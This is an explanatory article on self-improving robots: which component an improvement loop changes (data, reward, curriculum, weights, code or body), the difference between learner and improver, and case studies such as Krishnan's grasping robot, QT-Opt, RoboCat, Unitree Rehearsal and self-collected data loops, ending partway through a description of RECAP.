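# What self-improving robots actually change: data, reward, practice, weights, code or body

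## The parts of a robot that learns, and how an improvement loop works

A self-improving robot gets better at a task by using the record of its own attempts. Robot arms were learning to pick things up by trial and error well before language models could write robot software, but the term now covers a wider range of systems. Some retrain a neural network on their failures. Others leave the network unchanged and rewrite the software around it, the scoring, or the list of practice tasks, and a few alter the robot's body. The boldest claim is recursive self-improvement, in which a system also revises its method of improving and uses the revised method in later rounds.

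*Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small grasping robot and gives nearly every setting, which makes it a useful example. The robot exists only in simulation, which limits its results, but most learning robots have the same parts.

### The parts

The body is a Franka hand, a gripper with two parallel fingers that open 8 cm. It floats in the simulator without an arm because the study is about where to grip an object, not how to reach it. The sensor input is a point cloud of 128 points on the object's surface, like those a depth camera measures, with random errors of up to 5 mm.

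The policy is the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Here it is a small network that takes the 128 points and returns seven numbers, which are three coordinates for each of the two contact points and an angle of approach. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called its weights. Many current robots use a far larger policy called a vision-language-action model (VLA), which plays the same role in the loop but takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

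A policy usually starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly, mostly by a person steering the robot. Krishnan and colleagues instead started their policy by having it copy grasps from Contact-GraspNet, an older network that proposes grasps for unfamiliar objects. They added human demonstrations later, only for objects the robot kept dropping. A person in a virtual-reality headset picked up the virtual object by hand, and training used only the two points where the fingers touched it, because a human hand and a two-finger gripper move too differently for the gripper to copy the hand.

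From there the policy improves by reinforcement learning: it tries grasps and receives a score for each. That score is the reward, and in this robot it is a sum of four terms:

$$\text{reward} = \text{lift} + 0.3 \times \text{coverage} + 0.4 \times \text{closeness} + \text{similarity}$$

The lift term is the height of the lift as a fraction of 5 cm, or zero if the fingers are not touching the object. The other terms are hints that reward finger coverage, contacts close to the surface, and a grip near one that Contact-GraspNet rates highly. The hints don't count toward success, which requires the object to rise at least 5 cm with the fingers in contact. A robot can therefore collect reward without lifting the object that far.

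A simulator can read off the height of an object, but a real robot needs another way to score a grasp. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) provided one for seven KUKA arms, each with a two-finger gripper and one camera over its shoulder. The reward was 1 for holding an object above a certain height and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for each step. To check a grasp, the system dropped the object and compared camera images. Nobody had to label anything, and the arms made over 580,000 attempts in several weeks. The finished policy picked up 96% of objects it had not seen in training.

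The curriculum is the choice and order of practice tasks. For Krishnan's robot, it covers 451 objects from 57 families, with a share of the attempts set aside for repeating earlier failures. The robot practises in a simulator, a program that computes what the hand and object would physically do. With 256 copies running side by side, one training run completes about 614,000 grasps, slightly more than the seven real arms managed in weeks. However, every simulated object has the same mass and friction, and nobody calibrated the contact physics against a real gripper. Some robots practise instead inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action.

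Two kinds of software connect these parts. The training code runs the attempts, computes the reward and adjusts the weights. The harness is the ordinary software around the model while it works. It calls the model's skills, keeps its memory and handles errors. Krishnan's robot has a simple harness, a script that inserts the hand, closes the fingers, lifts and holds. In a separate test with a simulated arm, the harness also allows three tries per object and mirrors the approach when the arm cannot reach. In other robots, the harness can be most of the system. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts, memory, skills, recovery logic and controller code as parts of the harness.

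### Once round the loop

The loop begins with a rollout, one attempt at a task recorded from start to end. The simulated hand tries to grasp an object, and the simulator checks whether the hand lifted it. If the grasp fails, the object and its exact pose go into a queue, and 10% of all attempts are repeats from that queue. An entry leaves the queue after one success, or moves to a list of cases for a person to review after four failed repeats.

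Three training runs produced 600 such cases, but many turned out not to be hard. Krishnan and colleagues had each of the three finished policies try every case twice. The policies succeeded all six times on 120 cases, and at most once on only 153. A list of failures collected during training therefore includes some caused by bad luck and some that the policy has since learned to avoid. This makes judging an attempt harder than it sounds, even with a perfect view of the object.

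The researchers kept 71 of the 153 hard cases hidden for testing and gave the other 82 to a demonstrator, who was one of the authors. In 32 minutes, the demonstrator made 113 attempts, produced 58 usable demonstrations and marked 23 cases as impossible. To decide whether a demonstration was usable, an automatic check tried its two contact points with the robot's own hand at different angles. When a grip worked, the check repeated it four times with random errors in position and angle, and at least half of the repeats had to lift the object.

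Then came the update. Training started again from the policy that had copied Contact-GraspNet, this time with 10% of attempts on the demonstrated cases. The test compared the results on separate sets of objects:

| Success in lifting (%) | Unseen objects, lying flat | Hard cases, demonstrated | Hard cases, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.6 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 83.1 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
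| With the 58 demonstrations | 85.2 | 45.2 | 33.6 |

The middle row shows that reinforcement learning made the robot much better on average but worse on the hard cases, a drop that testing only the average would have missed. Some of the drop comes from selection, because the hard cases were chosen because these policies failed them. A fresh run that wasn't used to choose the cases scored 21.2% on the demonstrated ones and 26.1% on the hidden ones. So the gain on demonstrated cases looks solid, and the gain on hidden cases is probably smaller than the table suggests. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the human, since the new run added imitation and extra practice on hard cases at the same time.

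The last step is to put the new version to use. A robot at work needs a deployment gate here, a check the new version must pass before it replaces the one in service. Krishnan's robot never got that far. The QT-Opt arms did go on to another round, as a later dataset shows. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) used 559,642 real attempts for training, 61% of them made by already trained policies and the rest by a simple scripted policy. A training run becomes part of a loop when the new version gathers the experience for its successor. Closing the loop means doing the steps that connect one round to the next: judging, resetting the scene, updating and starting again.

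The improvement loop takes hours to months. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) separates it from the fast loop of acting, which takes milliseconds to seconds and leaves the policy, memory and body description unchanged. A robot that misses a cup and gets it on the second try has corrected itself, but it has improved only if some change lasts past the reset boundary, the point at which temporary state is wiped.

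### Learner and improver

The learner is the part of a system that does the task, and it includes the policy, skills and memory. The improver is the set of procedures that make the learner better by choosing experience, judging it, updating the learner and accepting changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a grasping robot. If the robot retrains on its failed grasps, the learner changes. If the system finds it has too few examples of objects slipping, revises how it samples failures, and keeps the revised rule for all later training, the improver has changed.

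They write this as two update equations. The first gives the learner for the next round:

$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t)$$

The second does the same for the improver:

$$\varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts rounds. $x_t$ is the learner in round $t$, $\varphi_t$ is the improver, and $D_t$ is the experience available in that round. $U$ is the operation that produces the next learner, and its subscript $\varphi_t$ marks that the current improver determines how. $R$ is the operation that produces the next improver. In ordinary robot learning $R$ does nothing, so $\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$ and the same recipe runs every time on fresh data. The recursive case needs the new improver to go back into the learner's equation one round later:

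$$x_{t+2} = U_{\varphi_{t+1}}(x_{t+1}, D_{t+1})$$

Nothing in the algebra requires the new improver to be a better one, which takes a separate experiment to establish.

Krishnan's robot fits the notation well. The starting learner is the policy that copied Contact-GraspNet. The experience is the list of hard cases with the 58 demonstrations. The improver includes the reward formula, the 10% share for repeats, the limit of four failures and the check with the robot's hand. All of these stayed fixed during training because the researchers had set them.

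The improver changed once, before the reported runs. In an earlier experiment, the policy imitated demonstrations on every attempt at a demonstrated case, which pulled it away from grasps that already worked. The researchers then changed the rule so that the policy imitates only when the demonstrated grasp has just lifted the object. Experience led to a lasting change in how the robot learns, as in the improver's equation, but the researchers played the role of $R$. Han and colleagues call a revision recursive only if the system itself generates it, so this one does not qualify.

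In the same project, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, also attempted such a revision. The researchers let it directly edit the weights of Contact-GraspNet and test each edit on practice objects. Contact-GraspNet never runs on the finished robot, but it is part of the improver because it supplies the first examples and one term of the reward. The unedited network lifted 85 of 116 objects lying flat. The two edited versions lifted 79 and 83 and also did slightly worse on tilted objects, so the model undid both edits.

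The vocabulary is not settled. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "learning procedure" for what Han and colleagues call the improver, and "improver" for whatever revises that procedure, which is closer to Han's $R$. So "the improver stayed fixed" can be true in one survey's terms and false in the other's.

### Six components and four questions

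An improvement loop can change six things. In the grasping robot they look like this, with changes that are illustrations and not things the researchers did:

| Component | In the grasping robot | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Failed grasps and 58 demonstrations | A second session in the headset |
| Reward | The four-term sum | More weight on finger contact |
| Curriculum | 451 objects, 10% of attempts for repeats | More practice on bowls |
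| Weights | The numbers in the policy network | Another training run |
| Code | The lifting script and the training program | A second grip after a slip |
| Body | A two-finger hand that opens 8 cm | A wider gripper |

Knowing which type of component changed is not enough to tell whether the learner or the improver changed. A new line of code, for example, changes the learner if it is in the lifting script and the improver if it is in the training program. In doubtful cases, the answer depends on how the robot uses the component.

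One label came to cover all six partly because "self-improvement" refers to a result, a higher score after experience, and doesn't specify which part changed. Researchers working on reinforcement learning, curricula and program-writing agents each had their own version of that result, and their systems began to overlap as language models made rewards, harnesses and training scripts easy to rewrite. *Learning from Failure* (2026) applies "robot self-improvement" to a loop that sorts real rollouts into successes and failures, repairs the failed ones and retrains the policy. *RoboDoctor* (2026) applies "recursive self-improvement" to a method that trains nothing and has run only in simulation. Luo and colleagues list fifteen robot systems with recursive wording in their names or papers, including one that corrected a digital copy of a robot's workspace a single time. The word "recursive" probably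 also became less precise when it moved from software to robotics. A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises programs, can edit its own source code, so the learner and the improver may be the same program, and there is little need to say which of them got better. That distinction is hard to avoid on a robot, where a network that outputs two contact points, for example, cannot edit a training script.

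For any self-improving robot, it is useful to ask what changed, who closed the loop, who approved the new version for use, and whether the improver itself changed. Who closed the loop and who approved the new version are separate questions because a robot can practise without people and still need an engineer to approve the result. Luo and colleagues find that people can contribute at every stage, from giving demonstrations and performing resets to labelling outcomes, choosing between candidate versions and approving deployment. Zhou and colleagues observe that people still make the final choice of which update to adopt. A loop is human-bounded if people set the goal, the editable parts or the resources, or control the release of results, however little they do in between.

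In Krishnan's robot, the data and the weights changed, but the learning procedure did not. People closed the loop, with a good deal of automatic help, by retesting the failures, supplying the grips and restarting the training. Nobody approved the result for use because it was not deployed. QT-Opt also had a fixed learning procedure, and differs mainly in who closed the loop, since its robot arms collected and scored their own attempts.

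## How to find the component that changed

Krishnan's grasping robot is an easy case. More often, a paper or press release announces a better robot without making clear where the improvement lies. Four checks narrow it down:

1. List everything the system stores at the end of a round.
2. Find the reset boundary and cross off whatever disappears there.
3. Freeze or remove the remaining parts one at a time, and see whether the gain remains.
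4. Classify each part that matters by what the system uses it for, not by its format.

A press release rarely gives enough detail for all four. "Unknown" is then the right answer for the rest.

### The checks in practice

The list of components should cover more than the policy's weights. A robot may also keep recordings of its attempts, a library of skills, a world model, calibration values and the running statistics that a training algorithm uses to set the size of its next step. Some of these change every round without mattering much. For example, Han and colleagues treat updates to the running statistics as the ordinary operation of a fixed procedure, so a robot that stores new statistics has not revised how it learns.

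RECAP trains a vision-language-action model (VLA) on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. Each time it specialises the policy for a task, it starts again from a pretrained network. The growing collection of data carries over from round to round, and someone who checked only whether each round's weights came from the previous round's would miss it.

Researchers may reset a robot's temporary state after every attempt, after every task or only when they redeploy the robot, so a claim of lasting improvement means little until they say which. RoboMonkey samples several candidate actions and checks them before acting. CycleVLA predicts failures and backtracks to the start of a subtask. These corrections help only the current attempt. Weight changes can also be temporary, because some methods adjust the network during a task and may restore it before the next one.

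Removing parts one at a time matters most when several of them changed together. HarnessPAI, for example, revises the programs around a model between rollouts, and can later retrain the model on the successful attempts. In an invented example, a robot improved this way succeeds 60% of the time at the start, 70% with only the new programs, 65% with only the retrained model and 85% with both. The programs alone add 10 points and the retraining alone adds 5, so the other 10 points of the 25-point gain appear only when the two changes are combined. Readers can't tell this from a paper that reports only the rise from 60% to 85%.

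Removing a component to test its effect can give misleading results. An edited tool interface can make an older skill unusable, so a failure after a removal may only mean that one part depended on another. The rest of the system also has to stay the same, or an improvement that came from a better planner may be attributed to a bigger skill library. A fixed backup controller can hide a decline in the policy it protects, so the number of times it stepped in is worth checking.

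The last check is whether the learner or the improver changed. It also applies within a single skill library, which may hold both a program for grasping a cup and one for scheduling experiments.

### Doubtful cases

A robot can improve while its largest network stays frozen. In Q-Planning, described by Han and colleagues, a frozen policy proposes short sequences of movements, and a newly trained network called a critic evaluates them and influences which one the robot chooses. Without the critic, the robot would go back to its old choices. The changed component is therefore the critic's weights, and this counts as a change to the learner because the robot uses the critic to act.

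This kind of update has a ceiling. If each proposal has a chance $p$ of being good, and the policy makes $N$ independent proposals, the chance that at least one is good is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each of $N$ independent proposals succeeds with probability $p$, a perfect critic making a single decision will find a successful one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.2$ and $N = 10$, that is about 89%, compared with 20% for a proposal chosen at random. With $p = 0$ it is zero, because a critic can only choose among the movements the policy proposes.

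Q-VGM also learns to estimate the value of actions, but uses the estimates to update the network that generates the actions. The gain should therefore remain after the value estimator is removed, which makes the estimator part of the improver. Cases like Q-Planning are likely to become more common, since Nguyen and colleagues find that changes after deployment increasingly go into small, reversible modules and leave the main weights unchanged.

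In their main tests, Zeva and MemBodied used information from the current episode to adjust what the robot does. This can raise the score within the episode, but if the memory is then wiped, nothing has changed across the reset boundary. Comparing the robot's first attempt with a fresh attempt that starts with empty memory can check this. The same memory module could support lasting improvement if its contents carried over to later tasks, so the word "memory" in a paper's title doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

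A world model can be part of the learner, when it helps a robot plan, and part of the improver, when it generates training data. *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025), an open-source model from the Chinese humanoid robot maker Unitree, does both. It predicts what will happen next to improve the robot's decisions, and it also works as a simulator that produces training data. Testing these uses separately takes two experiments, one that switches off the predictions while the robot works and another that trains the same policy without the generated data.

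The world model may not have changed at all. Imagine-RL freezes both the VLA and the world model and trains a separate controller or critic on the imagined outcomes, so its gain comes from that smaller part. When a planning robot fails, it helps to know whether the prediction was wrong or the robot carried out a sound plan badly, because only a wrong prediction calls for a better world model.

Some systems, such as FIND, use a helper policy to collect experience and remove it for the test. During collection, the helper steers the robot out of states near failure, and the main policy then trains on the corrections. If the main policy does better alone after this training, its weights have changed in a useful way, and the helper was part of the improver. If the helper stays on during the test, the score measures both policies together. A useful paper would report the main policy's score alone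 before and after training, and the score with the helper, since the helper also uses computing time on every run.

### Two other ways to divide a robot

*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) divides the system differently. It proposes five software components: the robot's memory, its choice of task, its predictions about the environment, its internal representation of its own body, and the design of its model. A sixth component covers changes to the hardware. The paper also describes what should trigger a change in each component. For example, a robot should update its representation of its body when the body's expected and actual states disagree, and should change its hardware only when software cannot compensate.

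Feng and colleagues' scheme usefully distinguishes a robot that learns its arm has bent from a robot that gets a new arm. It is less helpful for ordinary training, because it classes a change to model parameters alone as "adaptive" and reserves "self-evolving" for changes to the system that produces the behaviour. QT-Opt's arms, which improved by adjusting weights under a fixed recipe, would not count as self-evolving. The scheme's model-design component also groups the network's architecture with its training strategy and evaluation criteria, so it mixes the learner with the process that improves it. Feng and colleagues present the scheme as a vision and write that no existing system realises all of it.

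Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed humanoid as a tuple, an ordered list of five parts:

$$s_\tau = (\pi_\tau, \Phi_\tau, \mathcal{M}_\tau, \mathcal{W}_\tau, \mathcal{B}_\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ counts rounds of improvement, $\pi$ is the policy, $\Phi$ is perception, $\mathcal{M}$ is memory, $\mathcal{W}$ is the workflow that breaks tasks into steps, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the body as represented in software. The tuple excludes the settings of the update mechanism, which separates the learner from the improver. It also distinguishes a robot that sees better from one that moves better, even when both improved through new weights.

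In this tuple, memory includes the skill library, the recorded experience and the world model's parameters, which can serve very different purposes. The body includes both calibration and physical shape. Rewards and practice tasks have no entry of their own, so a reader has to look for them in the update mechanism.

The table applies each scheme to the same changes. Where a definition does not settle the matter, it gives the closest fit.

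| Change | Six components | Feng and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy retrained by a fixed recipe | Weights | Adaptive, not self-evolving | Policy |
| World model retrained | Weights | Environment prediction | Memory |
| New program in the skill library | Code | Memory | Memory |
| New reward formula | Reward | Closest to model design | Update mechanism |
| Arm recalibrated | Code, as a stored setting | Representation of the body | Body |
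| Wider gripper fitted | Body | Hardware | Body |

The division into data, reward, curriculum, weights, code and body is also imprecise. "Weights" covers policies, critics and world models, and a skill library counts as code or data depending on what it holds. But the division gives reward and curriculum their own categories, which is useful because many systems described as self-improving change those components.

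Nguyen and colleagues also set three conditions for calling an update self-evolution: it must come from experience, it must last, and the robot must be able to start exploration, reflection or reconfiguration itself. The first two fit the checks above well. The third is harder to apply because the same survey allows for "passive" self-evolution, in which only outside data and control trigger the update. It is cleaner to establish what changed before asking whether the robot started the change.

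### Unitree Rehearsal

On 22 October 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told a company conference in Hangzhou that he wanted AI to take over much of the work of developing robot skills. Public information about the project, called Unitree Rehearsal, comes from press reports of his speeches. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* has the fullest description, in which AI agents search for research papers, write control code for a robot, test the code and train in simulation. The best results go on to real robots, and a separate evaluation system scores them for the next round.

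Wang said that Unitree's robots now plan routes fairly well but that their success at grasping can drop sharply with unfamiliar objects, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026). He proposed the self-improving loop as the way to fix this.

If Rehearsal works as described, a round would produce new control code and probably new weights. Both would change the learner, because the robot uses them to move. None of the reports describes the system rewriting its search for papers, its training procedure or its scoring, any of which would change the improver.

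Wang said that a stronger base AI model makes the loop more effective, so Unitree's robots could also improve just because another company released a better model. A fair test would keep the base model fixed and compare the robots before and after several rounds of the loop.

Unitree has not shown such a test in any of these accounts. The conference videos showed robots using OpenAI's GPT-6 to paint and plan routes, and ITHome's *宇树科技王兴兴：我很害怕浪费每一天，这代人有希望把人形机器人生产力提升到下一个台阶* (2026) adds washing brushes and playing Go. Wang said the robots did these things with no training at all. That is interesting evidence about GPT-6 but not evidence for Rehearsal, since a robot that had no training for a task did not learn it from its own attempts. The videos also did not show how reliably the robots could repeat the performance in unfamiliar places.

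Xataka considers what Unitree has revealed closer to a proof of concept, with the method's efficiency and real-world success still unproven. The project is also at an early stage. etnet's *【ＡＩ】宇樹科技王興興：物理AI現突破苗頭，快則一兩年取得關鍵進展* (2026) reports that Unitree was doing preliminary research on a "self-evolution V1.0" model.

Accounts of the human role differ. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) describes robots that improve "without any input from human engineers", then adds that people will still give feedback and assess performance. Wang, quoted in the same article, is more modest. He expects AI to take on more of the planning and iteration, "reducing the need for human intervention".

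Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：在推动物理AI机器人模型研发* (2026) reported that Unitree's Wang Xingxing said in August that people would help evaluate and score the results. ITHome's account of the October speech says an AI model does the scoring and doesn't mention people, while Xataka reports that people contribute when needed.

The statement in Lianhe Zaobao's October report that people need only give an occasional push, a tick or some feedback may not describe Unitree's present practice. In UDN's *宇樹：機器人年底進入家庭 將可按指令完成整理房間等任務* (2026), a similar remark from the same speech refers to leading AI companies, where models write code and collect data with light human guidance. The reports also leave out who chooses the skills to develop, who picks up a robot that has fallen, and who approves new code for customers' robots.

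Two weeks later, on 5 November, Wang said that automated self-improvement had moved more slowly in robotics, including at Unitree, than in large AI models, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). He added that Unitree could afford to deploy 10,000 robots for testing and evaluation, which he expected to speed up the self-improvement loop.

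## Loops that change the collected data

Ten thousand robots under test would produce a great many recordings, and the simplest improvement loop feeds such recordings back into training. The robot attempts a task, a filter keeps the attempts that succeeded, and the training set stores them beside the human demonstrations. A fixed recipe then trains a new policy on the larger set, and that policy makes the next attempts:

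$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{\tau \text{ from } \pi_t : f(\tau) = 1\}, \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \text{Train}(D_{t+1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data stored by round $t$, $\pi_t$ is the policy, $\tau$ is a rollout, and $f$ is the filter, which returns 1 for a success. "Train" is the fixed training recipe, so the weights change only because the data changes. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) trained most of their policies from scratch in each round, so only the data carried over.

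Filtering by success skews the new data toward what the robot can already do. In an invented example, a robot meets easy and hard starting positions equally often and succeeds from 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Of every 100 attempts that pass the filter, 90 began from an easy position.

### RoboCat

Google DeepMind's RoboCat, from 2023, is a well-known early version of this loop. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, describe one network of 1.18 billion parameters that controls several types of robot arm. A picture of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl, tells the network what to do. Adding a new task takes five steps:

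1. People steer a robot through the task 100 to 1,000 times.
2. Further training on those demonstrations turns a copy of the network into a specialist, which may get worse at the old tasks.
3. The specialist practises on real robots, which record its attempts.
4. The recordings and the demonstrations join the pool of earlier data.
5. Training on the whole pool produces a new generalist.

The researchers trained a classifier to judge the attempts, using recordings in which people had marked the moment the robot solved the task. They often reset the scene by using tasks that undo each other. For example, after one policy put a gear on a peg, another took it off.

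RoboCat also keeps failed attempts, because the last camera image of any attempt can serve as its goal picture. A robot that drops an apple beside a bowl, for example, has still demonstrated how to get an apple to that spot. *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement* (2020) had used a similar idea, treating a failed attempt at one task as a possible demonstration of another.

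The finished generalist trained on 240 task variations, and the researchers used another 13 to test its ability to specialise. The work involved 36 real arms of three types. Only a few tasks went through the self-improvement steps, which were lifting fruit and vegetables and stacking blocks in a few ways. On these tasks, the generalist's success rate ranged from 17% for an inverted pyramid to 54% for lifting. People steering the robot built the pyramid in only 52% of attempts.

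In a separate experiment to isolate the value of the practice data, Bousmalis and colleagues trained two smaller networks on the same demonstrations of four new tasks. They also gave one network the specialists' practice recordings, and it did better on all four tasks. The experiment does not show whether the recordings helped more than extra demonstrations would have. The researchers completed only one round of the loop, so they did not test whether the gains continue with more rounds.

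The RoboCat study covered 253 tasks in total, and most of the data for them came from people steering robots or from specialised policies trained in simulation. The robot did not improve during practice, because the specialist's weights stayed frozen while it collected data. The Independent's *Google’s DeepMind unveils AI robot that can teach itself without supervision* therefore overstated the result when it reported that RoboCat trained itself to perform 253 tasks and steadily improved as it practised. Bousmalis and colleagues write that RoboCat's self-improvement is "not autonomous", since people start and stop the collection.

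The researchers set RoboCat's tasks by choosing what to demonstrate. The classifier judged the practice attempts, and people counted the successes in the final tests by hand. The researchers also decided when to train the next generalist, which they used only for research.

### AutoRT and SOAR

In two systems from 2024, AI models help choose the robots' tasks. In AutoRT, from Google DeepMind, one model describes what a mobile robot's camera sees and another proposes things to do there. Written rules exclude some proposals, such as tasks that involve people or sharp objects, and people supervise the fleet.

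AutoRT is more a way of collecting data than a complete loop. *ENPIRE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that develop robot policies, classifies it as offline collection, in which the fleet gathers data without using it to update the policy along the way. Researchers still had to judge how useful the data was and train on it separately.

SOAR, from the University of California, Berkeley, also retrains the robot's policy. A model that reads images and text proposes a task for a robot arm at a table, and the policy attempts it. The same kind of model then judges from the camera images whether the attempt worked. The researchers chose the tables and objects, which limited what the robot could try, and they decided when to retrain and how to test the result.

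### What self-collected data is worth

Mirchandani and colleagues first tried to run such a loop on useful household tasks, but had to settle for simpler ones each time. They judged laundry too varied and chose folding a sock instead. After 250 demonstrations, the policy succeeded only about 30% of the time.

Recognising a folded sock was also difficult. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 demonstrations and 700 labelled attempts, and it still made mistakes in 10% to 20% of cases. That matters more than it sounds. If a policy succeeds with probability $s$ and the classifier errs at rate $e$ on successes and failures alike, the share of failures among the attempts it keeps is

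$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)s}$$

With $s = 0.3$, about 21% of the kept "successes" that the next policy would copy are failures if the error rate is 10%, and about 37% are if it is 20%.

Hanging an oven mitt on a hook was easier to judge because a simple colour check was enough, but the mitt seemed to change. The success rate of one fixed policy fell over several hundred attempts in a day and recovered after the mitt had been left alone for hours. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, until the researchers tied a string to it. For their real-robot comparisons, they ended up using two tasks with rigid objects, hanging a roll of tape on a hook and putting a nut on a peg.

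The researchers added five simulated tasks and collected more than 100 hours of autonomous data. Adding the robot's successful attempts to the human demonstrations raised success by 10% to 20% on average, but sometimes lowered it slightly. Further rounds helped on some tasks, but the gains usually levelled off, and performance got worse on one simulated task. Adding a few more human demonstrations generally helped more than adding self-collected data, even when there was ten times as much of it.

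The starting positions of new demonstrations also mattered. Human demonstrations from positions where the robot had failed helped more than the same number from random positions. But when the robot collected more of its own successes near those positions, it gained nothing over random collection. The failures were useful for finding where the robot needed help, but training on its own successes didn't provide that help.

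Mirchandani and colleagues point out limits to this result. Their policies learned one task at a time and started from scratch, without the large-scale pretraining that many robot policies now have. The researchers also assumed that people would be available to give the extra demonstrations, which is reasonable in a laboratory but harder to sustain across a large fleet.

### Collecting where the robot is weak

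Random data collection becomes less useful as a robot improves, because failures become rare. A policy that fails 2% of the time produces only about 20 failures in 1,000 attempts. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a model to predict which situations are risky, collecting more data in those situations and using that data to train a specialist policy.

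This makes rare dangers too common in the specialist's training data, which distorts what it learns. He and colleagues compensate by changing how often training draws on each situation, so that one that is five times too common in the data counts for roughly a fifth as much. They also keep the old policy for ordinary situations and use a risk estimate to choose between it and the specialist. Together, the two policies cut failure rates by 59% to 67% in locomotion and manipulation, but by only 8% to 25% on VLA benchmarks.

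EmbodiRSI (2026) tests more directly where to collect data. Han and colleagues describe a system that gathers corrections and targeted demonstrations in a simulation matched to the robot's workplace, then continues training on the real robot. Static collection keeps to its original plan, whereas adaptive collection moves toward the current policy's weaknesses. In simulation, success was 59.3% with static collection and 79.9% with adaptive collection. The 59.3% is therefore not the robot's score before it learned anything.

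Both versions ended with 400 retained trajectories, or recorded movements, for each subtask, so the 20.6-point difference probably comes from what the recordings contain. However, Han and colleagues warn that the same amount of retained data can take different amounts of effort to collect. Getting 400 recordings takes 800 attempts if half are good enough to keep, but 2,000 if only one in five is. Collection aimed at weaknesses probably involves more discarded attempts, so the advantage per hour of collection could be smaller.

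Han and colleagues' account shows that the system steered its own data collection. The "RSI" in its name stands for recursive self-improvement, but the results don't show that the system revised its rule for finding weaknesses. It is unknown who set the subtasks, who judged success and who approved the retrained policy for the real robot.

RoboCoach, another system in Han and colleagues' survey, shows a similar effect with human data on a real arm. It uses a world model to decide which skills need practice, and people gave 150 extra demonstrations over three rounds. Success on three tasks rose from 13.3% to 75.0%, while spreading the demonstrations evenly reached only 30.0%. This agrees with the 2024 finding that demonstrations near failures are more useful.

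*AdaRSI* (2026) changes how new data is filtered. A recording can show a success and still be useless for training, so the system trains a temporary copy of the policy on each new batch and keeps the batch only if the copy improves. An AI agent first tries to fix problem steps of a task in the harness, then decides which ones need new data. It can also generate the demonstrations, by running the policy or by writing a program that performs the movement. The test measures usefulness for training more directly than a success label does, but it requires a training run per batch. Any measured gain above zero is enough, so a useless batch can pass by chance, especially if the agent keeps revising and retesting it.

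### Later results on self-collected data

The more encouraging recent results come from systems that add something the 2024 policies lacked. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds a better data collector, in which a language-model agent manages each task and hands over to a trained policy for the parts the policy can do. The researchers trained one policy on selected recordings of this combined system and another on the same number of expert demonstrations, then tested both without the agent. They report that the two kinds of data were equally effective.

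This is good evidence against the claim that self-collected data must be inferior, but it differs from the 2024 test in two ways. First, the policy learned from a system more capable than itself, whereas Mirchandani's policies could copy only their own successes. Second, the experts were probably not people, because the tests used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark whose recordings Han and colleagues describe as the output of generated task programs. Equal value per recording also doesn't account for the cost of running the agent.

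The same loop also made the system cheaper and faster to run, even though it already succeeded almost every time. After retraining on the system's own data, the policy could take over earlier in each task, which reduced the cost of calling the language model by 41.3% and the time per attempt by 37.5% across 50 tasks, without lowering the success rate. A second round on 30 tasks saved a further 18% to 27% and kept success above 98%.

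Pretraining may also matter. In 2025, *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* tested policies built on large pretrained models, which the 2024 study had left out. The policies first learned from demonstrations how to do tasks and estimate the number of steps remaining. That estimate then served as a score and a success check while a fleet of robots practised with little supervision. Demonstrations followed by practice used data much more efficiently than demonstrations alone. Because the practice stage used reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show that copying successful attempts would have been enough.

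Failed attempts can also become training data if something supplies the correction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use models of movement learned partly from videos of people to propose better actions for the moments where a robot failed. They then train the next policy on these corrections. Across seven real-world tasks, success rose from 40% to 81%. That is a much larger gain than Mirchandani and colleagues found, though the tasks and policies were different. The before-and-after figures also don't show whether the same effort spent on human demonstrations would have achieved more.

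## Loops that change the policy's weights

Sorting whole attempts into successes and failures wastes much of what a robot records. A robot may fold a shirt well for two minutes and then drop it, and a success filter would discard the good folding along with the drop. A successful attempt can also contain a fumble, which the next policy would copy. Several recent systems therefore score the actions within each attempt, so that both successful and failed attempts can improve the policy's weights. People choose the scoring method and training recipe beforehand, and neither changes between rounds.

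### RECAP

The American robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a VLA that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. In its announcement, also titled *π\*0.6* (2025), the company compares the method to learning from a good teacher, who demonstrates the job, corrects the pupil's mistakes and then leaves the pupil to practise.

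One round has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value model, trains on all the recordings of the task so far. It learns to predict how many steps remain before success.
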